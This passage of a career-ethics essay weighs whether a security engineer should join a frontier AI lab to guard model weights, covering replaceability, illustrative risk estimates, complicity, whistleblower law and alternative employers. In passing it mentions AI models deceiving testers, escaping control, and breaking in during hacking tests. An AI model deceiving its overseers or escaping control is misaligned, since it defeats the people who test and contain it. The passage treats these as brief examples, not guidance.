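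The harm from taking the job is also smaller if the lab would otherwise have hired another competent engineer, because that person would have brought most of the same skill and respectability. But a candidate who answers critics with "someone else would do it" has to apply the same discount to the good they hope to do by protecting the model weights.

### Why the discount is hard to estimate

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its first key ideas and later apologised for overstating it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes suggested a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It feared that it had also put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. Both mistakes come from discounting a person's impact almost entirely because someone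 else could fill the job. If the true discount is half, a person in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

The organisation gave several reasons to expect a smaller discount. The employer may find nobody else at that salary. The first choice may be much better than the second, since employers often say hiring is very hard. The person who would otherwise have taken the job is also free to do something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison with one substitute, because each hire sets off a chain of others. If the engineer from the bank joins a lab, the bank has to hire a replacement, perhaps from a hospital. The runner-up may go to a rival lab and protect its weights, in which case the hire has helped to protect two labs.

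In its guide to lab jobs, 80,000 Hours points out that an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. The guide concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. There is also a moral objection to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to kill them.

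A candidate can get some of the missing information by asking the hiring manager what the team would do if it couldn't fill the post. "We'd take our second choice" calls for a much larger discount than "we'd drop the project."

### Pay and vacancies

Labs pay security engineers very well. Anthropic advertised its Security Labs job at $405,000 to $485,000 a year, and in January 2026 it offered $300,000 to $405,000 to engineers who secure its applications. In October 2025, OpenAI offered $293,000 to $405,000 for infrastructure security, which includes protecting model weights. By June 2026, OpenAI offered up to $385,000 for both *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* and *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response*, and up to $445,000 for agent security. Both labs add shares to these salaries.

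The median advertised salary for security engineers on Fast AI Jobs is $210,000, based on 112 salaries, according to the site's copy of Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2026). Every lab range starts above that. The gap probably exaggerates how much more labs pay for the same person, since many of their jobs are senior and in expensive cities.

High pay is ambiguous evidence of how replaceable a hire is. It suggests that a lab can't get the people it wants for less, but it also attracts more applicants, so the runner-up may be excellent. Salaries haven't clearly been rising, either. In November 2025 OpenAI offered $325,000 to $405,000 for the insider-risk job in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, but by June both ends of the range were lower. The lower range may cover other places or less experienced people, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI was finding the job harder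 to fill.

On 13 February 2026, Anthropic first advertised a job for a senior engineer to protect model weights and training data. It was still advertising the job on 10 September, almost seven months later (Anthropic, 2026). That could mean that nobody suitable had applied, or that Anthropic had hired several people and wanted more. An applicant should ask how many people the lab has hired from the advertisement and how long it took to find the most recent hire.

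The 2026 security profile by 80,000 Hours says the field is short of people in infrastructure, hardware and verification, and of people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of how modern AI systems work. It also says there are far more junior than senior people. The profile gives no figures, and 80,000 Hours wrote it to encourage people to apply. But if it is right, an engineer with ten years' experience of protecting a bank's infrastructure would be much harder to replace than a recent graduate who wants to test products. Hiring the engineer would therefore have a larger effect, good or bad depending on whether the lab's work is beneficial.

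### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of an estimate fit together. Nobody should quote them as findings about a real lab.

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, and the whole security team's planned work would cut this to 6%. The team therefore removes 4 percentage points of risk. Suppose the candidate, compared with the next-best applicant, accounts for a hundredth of that cut, and there is an even chance that the lab carries the work through. The yearly gain from the hire is:

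4 points × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.02 percentage points

That is a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a theft each year. If a theft led to 10,000 deaths on average, the hire would save an average of two lives a year.

Now suppose that a catastrophe caused by the lab itself would be ten times as bad as a theft. The hire then does net harm if it raises the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by more than a tenth of 0.02 percentage points, which is 0.002 points, or one in 50,000. Here too, the candidate should count only the difference from the next-best applicant, leaving out help that the lab would have got anyway.

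It is hard to judge whether 0.002 points is a lot for one employee to add. Suppose the lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and about 5,300 employees, as Anthropic had in September. If every employee were equally responsible, each would account for slightly less than 0.0002 points, a tenth of the limit. If the lab's chance of causing a catastrophe were 10%, each would account for almost 0.002 points. An equal share is probably too high for someone who encrypts files and too low for someone who trains models.

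The limit can also be expressed in terms of time. If the hire brings the lab's next model forward by ten hours, as in the earlier rough calculation, that would add 0.002 points if bringing it forward by a year would add about 1.75. Many people who fear AI would put the danger of a year's acceleration much higher. They have reason to worry about the hire, at least if the lab would really have waited for its security team.

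### A trusted lab and a distrusted one

The next table keeps the risk of theft and the candidate's share the same and changes the two numbers that depend most on the lab's character. These numbers are invented too.

| | First example | Trusted lab | Distrusted lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the yearly chance of theft if the team's work goes ahead | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Candidate's share of the cut, compared with the next-best applicant | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
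| Chance that the lab carries the work through | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| How many times worse a catastrophe caused by the lab is than a theft | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Yearly gain from the hire | 0.02 points | 0.036 points | 0.008 points |
| Most the hire can add to the lab's own risk before doing net harm | 0.002 points | 0.0072 points | 0.0004 points |

A theft adds more risk at the trusted lab, because a careful developer loses sole control of the model. With these inputs, a hire there can add 18 times as much risk from the lab's own conduct as a hire at the less trusted lab before doing net harm. The hire would probably add less of that risk anyway, since a careful lab is less likely to use the extra help recklessly.

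If good engineers avoid the distrusted lab, its next-best applicant may be poor. If the candidate then accounts for a twentieth of the cut rather than a hundredth, the gain rises to 0.04 points and the limit to 0.002, the same limit as in the first example. An engineer might therefore do more to prevent theft at a lab that others avoid, if its managers let the work go ahead. But a weak runner-up would also have helped the lab less with everything else, so the harm from hiring the better candidate grows too.

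Nobody can measure most of these inputs. There is no track record from which to estimate the yearly chance of theft, and RAND's expert ratings of particular attack methods don't give a yearly risk for a particular lab or show how much one team would reduce it. The relative severity of two unprecedented disasters is a matter of judgement, and so is the hire's effect on the lab's own risk, which determines whether the hire does good or harm.

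The hiring manager may be willing to tell a candidate roughly how the runner-up compares. To judge whether the lab follows through on its security work, the candidate can ask how many of the team's large projects from the past two years are now in use, and who stopped the others.

Even modest uncertainty in each input compounds when the inputs are multiplied. Suppose the team's work could plausibly cut the chance of theft by 1 to 8 percentage points, the candidate's share could be a thousandth to a twentieth, and the chance of follow-through could be 20% to 90%. The gain is then between 0.0002 and 0.36 points, and the top of that range is 1,800 times the bottom. An engineer who arrives at a single confident figure has probably chosen the inputs to suit a decision they had already made.

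The calculation still helps show what the decision depends on. Doubling the chance that the lab follows through doubles the gain, but a better estimate of the risk of theft does not help a candidate whose projects the managers will cancel. The calculation also shows how little harm would cancel the benefit. An effect of one in 50,000 is far too small to observe, so a blameless year in the job would not be evidence that the hire had done net good.

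### George and the weapons laboratory

Even someone with reliable estimates might object to taking the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

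A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed. He held that people have a special responsibility for their own acts that they don't have for what others do after they refuse. He found it absurd to demand that someone who has built their life around a conviction set it aside because other people's plans have changed which act would produce the most happiness. He also rejected the reply that such a person is merely squeamish. George's discomfort expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he can't test that belief by counting the discomfort as more unhappiness.

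Williams didn't think a person should always refuse to do something terrible. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will release nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not only for the utilitarian's reasons.

George would be doing exactly what he opposes, whereas the engineer from the bank opposes the reckless training of powerful models and would spend the day preventing their theft. A closer comparison would be a George hired to lock up the laboratory's germs. He could take that job without betraying his convictions, since he presumably doesn't want thieves to have the germs either. But an engineer who had campaigned for years to close the lab might feel committed to giving it no help at all, so even locking up the models could be a betrayal.

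George's colleague wants him to take the job because he would advance the research more slowly than a zealous rival would. In a job guarding weights, a zealous rival would be an excellent substitute, so the engineer could decline with less worry. The colleague's reasoning suits insider-risk work better, because a scrupulous investigator might keep the job from someone who would gladly hunt for critics. But an insider-risk investigator is also more likely than most security staff to receive an order they think is wrong, so Williams's objection is stronger there too.

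### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks many controversial jobs are different. He mainly considers people who take such jobs for the pay and give much of it away. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hitman or a child trafficker. He asks which career an altruist has most reason to choose, and leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do.

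In one of his examples, Sophie considers working as an engineer for a petrochemical company. If she declined, someone else would take the job, and the company would probably emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Accepting would harm nobody and would help the people who received her donations. She might even find ways to reduce the emissions, which her replacement would not particularly want to do.

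Taking other jobs changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different poor people from those a substitute would have harmed. MacAskill relies on the view that harm someone foresees but doesn't intend can be easier to justify than harm they intend. If the trader avoids the most damaging trades, she does less harm than her substitute would, and has a reason to take the job even without her donations. If she does as much harm or more, the good she does has to be much greater than the harm. For example, it does not seem right to bomb a factory if this would kill 100 civilians and save 101 others.

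This makes the limit in the worked example too high. At 0.002 points, the hire does as much harm as good, so an engineer who thinks causing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it should refuse once the hire adds more than 0.001 points.

MacAskill also argues that a commitment can rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may be repelled by the idea of working for an oil company, even though the job might be a good way to limit climate change. Because the campaigner's deeper commitment is to the climate, integrity would require revising that aversion. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Karl Marx's research. An engineer who refuses all work at a lab should likewise ask whether the aim was to avoid the company or to prevent a disaster.

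Another of MacAskill's examples, Oskar Schindler, is less useful to a security engineer. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks people admire him partly because he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A security engineer does good by working better than the person the lab would otherwise have hired, and the lab benefits from that too. The engineer can't build strong defences without also letting the lab start training sooner. Doing the lab's commercial tasks badly on purpose would mean deceiving colleagues, and a security team can't function if they don't trust it.

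### Degrees of complicity

Williams and MacAskill both ask whether someone should take a job. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also ask how much blame goes with it. They argue that contributing to someone else's wrong is a matter of degree and can sometimes be right.

Lepora and Goodin's main case resembles defensive work inside a harmful enterprise. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the forces responsible controlled refugee camps in neighbouring countries and used the refugees as human shields. Aid organisations kept refugees alive, but the militias diverted some of the aid and grew stronger. According to Lepora and Goodin, the organisations knew this, or should have known, and so were complicit. In their view, the organisations were still right to give medical help at the height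 of a cholera epidemic, but should have refused to give aid at other times if their help to the militias outweighed their help to the refugees.

The United Nations refugee agency hired 300 people to deal with worsening security in refugee camps and gave them the power to arrest suspects. Camp leaders chose the recruits, so the new force gave those leaders more control over the refugees. Insider-risk staff can likewise give a lab's leaders more control over employees if the leaders decide whom to investigate.

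*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know, or should know, that they are contributing to a wrong. An engineer who distrusts a lab and joins it anyway would bear a high degree of responsibility. How bad the wrong is depends on what the lab does, and an engineer who thinks the lab is gambling with people's lives can't treat the badness as zero. Someone who encrypts model weights probably contributes little, because many other people's decisions come between that work and a disaster.

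Shared purpose is the easiest part of this formula to overlook. An engineer who wants only to prevent theft doesn't share the lab's aim of building ever stronger models. But labs pay partly in shares, and an engineer who hopes the shares will rise has begun to want the lab to succeed. Under the formula, that adds to the engineer's blame even if the work stays the same.

The formula also accounts for replaceability, but being replaceable is not an excuse. When four members of a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Lepora and Goodin answer that any one of the shots would have been decisive if the other three guns had jammed. They judge a contribution in advance, by how likely it is to be necessary for the wrong. An engineer therefore contributes little to whatever the lab does wrong, though more than nothing,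 if the next candidate is good and would take the job, and contributes more if their skills are rare.

The type of work also matters. The online summary compares a researcher who improves face recognition, and so contributes to later misuse, with consultants who install a biometric database that an oppressive regime will use to track innocent people. The consultants take part in the wrong itself. An engineer who protects weights is at most a contributor, like the researcher. Someone who sets up a lab's monitoring tools to catch employees who talk to safety auditors is more like the consultants.

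Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. Hugo Slim explains in a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, that they want people to recognise that they have "a case to answer" before they are too deeply involved to change course. By that standard, nearly everyone who takes a security job at a lab they believe is reckless has a case to answer, though many may have a good answer. Meaning well isn't a sufficient answer, because Lepora and Goodin hold that good intentions don't excuse people from blame for the consequences.

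They also reject using Williams's argument to keep aid workers out of the camps. They think the organisations didn't have to refuse complicity merely to preserve their integrity. If the organisations had refused during the epidemic, many refugees would have died within days, whereas if the engineer in the worked example refuses, the yearly chance of a theft rises by one in 5,000. When a good substitute is available, other people lose very little if an engineer declines for reasons of conscience. A specialist whom the lab can't replace would need a stronger reason to refuse, provided the lab would let that person's work go ahead.

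## Accepting, refusing, leaving or recommending the job

The engineer from the bank can't calculate whether a lab will let its security team do its work, but can ask. The best time to ask is before signing, when the lab still wants the engineer to accept the job.

### Questions for the interview

Most of the people who answer will be honest, but 80,000 Hours warns in its guide to lab jobs that a lab's staff are selected for believing in its decisions. It advises looking for signs that required a sacrifice from the company, such as large expenditures, and relying less on what the company says about itself. The questions below are about such signs.

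| Question | Answer that should count against the offer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the head of security report to? | An executive judged on release dates, with no route to the board |
| What was the most expensive thing the team asked for last year, and did it get it? | Nobody can name one, or the lab paid only for what customers demanded |
| When did security last hold up a launch or a training run? | Never, or the launch went ahead and the fix came later |
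| Which attackers do you plan to stop, and which have you decided not to? | "All of them", or a list that leaves out the lab's own staff, with no plan to add them |
| What happened to the last person whose serious warning managers rejected? | Nobody can think of a case, or the story is about that person's loyalty |
| May I talk to the outside assessors, and who gives permission? | "Use your judgement" |

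A good security team won't describe its defences to a stranger, so a refusal to name particular controls is reassuring. How the lab makes decisions is much less secret, so the candidate can ask the future manager, a current team member and a former one the same questions about it and see where their answers differ.

How much a bad answer matters depends on the job. Someone hired to encrypt saved copies of a model mostly needs a budget and time, and can do the work with little influence over launches. A bad answer about delaying launches or about rejected warnings is reason enough to refuse a job containing the lab's agents or defending against state attackers.

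The lab may also offer a different job from the one the candidate wanted. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles. A candidate who applied to protect model weights and is offered a job securing products should judge that offer as a new job.

Anyone who refuses the job should tell the hiring manager which of the lab's answers decided it. A single refusal won't change the lab's policy, but a specific reason, such as "I would have come if security could delay a launch", at least gives the head of security something to show the executives.

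### Shares, silence and OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement had no end date, and employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

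OpenAI backed down after Vox revealed the terms. It told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also said it would not enforce the promises they had signed, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, and that it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then.

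Employees faced this demand when they left, after they had already earned their equity. A candidate should therefore ask for the lab's standard exit papers and share plan rules along with the employment contract, and check whether any clause lets the company cancel vested shares, buy them back cheaply or stop their owner from selling. A lab that refuses to show a candidate these papers is unlikely to be more generous to departing employees.

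OpenAI's reversal was its own decision, and 80,000 Hours thinks a lab could still put pressure on people who leave. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned developers of the largest models from making contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the authorities. It doesn't forbid clauses against criticising the company in public, so the candidate still has to look for such a clause and ask the lab to remove it.

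Nobody should hire a security engineer who won't promise confidentiality, but the engineer can ask for written exceptions for reports to the authorities, advice from a lawyer and conversations with the assessors the lab has let in.

Owning shares in a lab can also keep people quiet, even when no contract clause requires it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a lab's safety team, warns that people who can't sell their shares still have a conflict of interest after they leave. The essay considers this less of a problem at publicly traded companies, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. An engineer who sells as soon as the rules allow has less to lose by resigning. Selling may also help with the next job, since governments and independent evaluators can be wary of people who still own shares in a lab.

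An engineer who leaves early may have to repay a signing bonus. California has restricted such "stay-or-pay" terms, but National Law Review's *California’s Latest Employment Laws* explains that the restrictions cover only contracts made from 1 January 2027 and exempt some recruitment and retention programmes. Someone with an offer in December 2026 should ask a lawyer whether to wait a few weeks before signing.

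### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The text on FindLaw defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident is unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* therefore suggests that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on a lab's information security. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, and a court may have to decide between the two. The law doesn't cover contractors, though a contractor who works full-time for a single lab might persuade a court that they are an employee.

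An engineer might find that far too many people have access to the weights of an unreleased model. If a large lab has promised tighter access in its published framework, it is violating that framework, and any employee may report the violation to the authorities.

A vague safety framework leaves a lab's own security staff with less protection. If the lab has promised nothing, an engineer needs, to be protected, reasonable cause to believe there is a danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack in which a thief personally directed the stolen model would fall outside the definition, however great the damage.

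The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An employee who reasonably believes the lab has missed the deadline may report the failure. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident mainly when it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

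Under the section on retaliation, a covered employee may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except for any director accused in a report. Every developer covered by the law must tell covered employees about these rights. A candidate can ask to see that notice and ask whether the lab counts its security staff as covered.

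Reporting anonymously gives security staff little protection. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who made a report, and that the law doesn't expressly stop them from trying. Only two or three people may know about a given security flaw, and the colleagues who could trace the report may be on the same team.

An engineer who loses the job after reporting has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, for legitimate reasons. That rule favours employees, who rarely have proof of a manager's motives. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

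California can fine a lab up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is small next to the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the Act starts to define a developer as large. The Institute for Law & AI expects the threat of a lawsuit to deter labs more, because an employee who sues could get damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts further litigation over what a court can award. An engineer who sues might not win enough to cover a year without a salary.

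Congress has not yet passed a law specifically protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's May 2025 bill would suit security staff better than SB 53 does. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. They could also report a "substantial and specific" danger without having to predict 50 casualties. Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November.

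In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had still not agreed on that bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but what they will do about AI is still unclear, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

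Congress could also replace California's rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its sponsors says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. An engineer thinking of reporting something in 2027 should first check whether SB 53 still applies.

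The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and in some cases it protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. Unlike SB 53, it also covers family members, which matters when both members of a couple work in AI. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, and those laws may not protect an engineer employed in San Francisco.

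### When the evidence is itself a secret

A security engineer's most convincing evidence is often the most dangerous to publish, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who publishes it. Revealing that thieves could reach the weights through a particular supplier tells them where to start, whereas a researcher can tell the public that a model deceived its testers without helping anyone misuse it.

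Security staff who handle such evidence are also easy to accuse of leaking. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. An engineer who has to talk to outsiders should therefore get written permission that names the people, the subjects and the means of communication.

A report can usually describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it. The engineer might tell the attorney general that an ordinary employee could copy the lab's newest model, and name the managers who have known this since March. The engineer can share the method only with the people who have to fix the problem, unless investigators ask for it and have a safe way to receive it. The engineer should also see a lawyer before copying any documents. An employee who takes home a list of weaknesses looks like a thief to the insider-risk team, and the lab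 would have a genuine reason to dismiss them.

### Signs that it is time to leave

Views can shift slowly enough that the person holding them doesn't notice, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns. The engineer should therefore write down before the first day what would be a reason to go, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work at the lab or own its shares. The two of them can reread it every six months. A list might look like this:

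- A manager asks for a misleading account of an incident, whether for a regulator, an assessor or a customer.
- The lab uses the security team's tools to find out who reported a danger to the authorities.
- The lab trains or releases a model without the protections its own framework requires, and keeps quiet about it.
- Managers cancel the project the engineer came to do, or postpone it twice without setting a new date.
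- The engineer has spent more than three months on product work that was supposed to be temporary.
- The main reason to stay is the next instalment of shares.

Either of the first two is reason to leave at once, and perhaps to report the lab. The others are reason to talk to the manager and set a deadline. Three months is an arbitrary limit, but the engineer chose it before having anything to lose, so it is more trustworthy than a limit that seems reasonable later. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough money and friends outside the company to make quitting a real option.

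An engineer who leaves carelessly can expose the models they came to protect. They also may not get a notice period. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Handover notes should therefore be up to date from the first month and stay on the lab's own systems, and no important control should depend on one person's memory or password.

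An engineer who has time to plan can avoid leaving during an incident or while the team is moving the model weights to new machines. They can also give their successor a list of unfixed weaknesses. The lab can be asked to close all the engineer's accounts and confirm it in writing, so that nobody can blame the engineer for a later break-in. The engineer should also set a final date and keep to it, because a security team always has another urgent problem.

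Someone who resigns in public can still protect the lab's secrets by talking about its decisions and leaving out its defences. For example, they could say that managers overruled the security team twice. Saying that the lab still hasn't isolated its training network would also warn the public, but it would help a spy decide what to attack.

### Other places to do the work

Much of the outside work still helps the distrusted lab, but it usually helps other labs too and doesn't add the engineer's name to the distrusted lab's staff.

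| Option | What the engineer might do there | Effect on the distrusted lab |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Test models and advise on rules for labs | Little direct help, and it may face stricter demands |
| RAND and other think tanks | Develop security standards and ways to verify treaties | It can use whatever they publish, as can its rivals |
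| The SL5 Task Force | Design protection against the most capable states | Stronger defences, if it adopts the designs |
| Security firms that serve several labs, such as Irregular | Test models and defences for clients | Direct help, if it is a client |
| Nonprofits such as Redwood Research | Study how to contain AI systems that misbehave | Safer agents, which it can then use more widely |
| A lab the engineer trusts more | The same work as at the distrusted lab | A stronger competitor, which may also make it hurry |

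The drawback of most of these jobs is that nobody outside a lab can encrypt its weights. A standard protects nothing until a lab adopts it or a government requires it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* makes the same point about researchers, who have to persuade the people who handle the systems before their findings change anything. But outsiders can contradict a lab in public, which its employees can seldom do.

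Government work is the best choice for an engineer who wants to avoid helping the lab. It pays less, and getting a security clearance can take a long time, but governments badly need the expertise. In 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to disable Fable, the public version of its Mythos model, a few days after release. 80,000 Hours calls the government's handling haphazard and cites it as a reason for more experts to apply. An official who understands how thieves steal weights could also help write rules that require reckless labs to pay for protection against theft by states.

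Work on SL5 suits someone who wants to stop states from stealing models but doesn't want to join any particular lab. It strengthens every lab that uses the SL5 designs, including the worst, though a lab that doesn't care about theft by states probably won't use them.

A job at a security firm can be much like a job at a lab. An engineer at Irregular might spend a year testing models for the company they refused to join, so they should ask whether staff can refuse to work for a particular client. Testing models' hacking ability is also risky, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed.

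According to 80,000 Hours, even nonprofits and small companies can match the salaries of other security jobs, though not those of the leading labs. An engineer who works at a bank might therefore be able to move to one of these organisations without a pay cut.

A more trusted lab offers the most similar work, but the engineer should still ask the same interview questions there and check the lab against the list of signs. Jacob Coxon, for example, moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety and resigned within the year.

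### Options for advisers and job boards

An adviser who knows the candidate can go through all of this with them, but a job board can only list the job, add a warning, put it in a separate section or remove it.

The case for listing jobs at these labs is strongest for security roles. Elizabeth pointed out in a comment on Raemon's post that security engineers, unlike safety researchers, might not think of applying unprompted. Jeff Kaufman didn't object to dropping the safety research jobs, since the right people already knew about them. By that reasoning, delisting does little harm to hiring for safety research but may do a lot of harm to hiring for security.

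Her point has probably weakened since 2024. After a summer of headlines about AI models breaking into companies, nearly all experienced security engineers must know that labs need them. They may still not know which of the many jobs called "security" involve protecting the weights, and a job board can tell them if its staff have read the advertisements carefully.

Elizabeth doubted that any number of warnings, though easy to add, could remove the suggestion that the board approves of the job. Warnings might even make the job more attractive, because readers could wonder why the board would list something so dangerous if it weren't also valuable. A specific warning probably works better than a general one. Neel Nanda suggested giving the warning one would give a friend who wanted to join. For OpenAI, he thought this was the threat to equity that people had already earned, which he considered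 more important to mention than the clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators.

Habryka wanted the warnings to be as harsh as the facts warranted. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that if a job board tells people to treat a company as hostile, the company may treat the board as hostile too, and applicants would then have to hide that they had taken its advice. Habryka thought a board should never send people in as secret agents and should accept any retaliation. Habryka is right about secrecy in security jobs, because someone who hides their connections to join the team that guards the weights is acting like the spies that team is supposed to catch.

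Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the board into organisations it endorsed and a wider list of jobs that might do good. He would have preferred to put the wider list on another website under another name, so that it didn't benefit from the reputation of the organisation running the board. He was also open to grades in between, such as "partially endorsed". Kaufman suggested a milder fallback, in which the board would hide the difficult cases until a reader clicked to see more.

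A separate section of the job board suits security jobs at distrusted labs better than the other options do. Skilled engineers can still find the jobs there, and readers can see the board's opinion of the employer without reading a disclaimer. The board would have to judge each organisation openly, revise those judgements when a lab changes, and leave out jobs that are security in name only, such as selling a lab's products to banks.

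Raemon's main worry was that a public listing can't select for people with the judgement to work at such a place. An adviser could partly address this by advertising the problem without naming the employer. The notice would invite people with several years of experience in infrastructure or hardware security to talk to an adviser, who could discuss particular labs and alternatives. 80,000 Hours already offers free individual advice and recommends it to anyone considering a job at an AI company. This approach would reach fewer people than a listing, but the job needs only one person, and hiring the wrong one could do harm.
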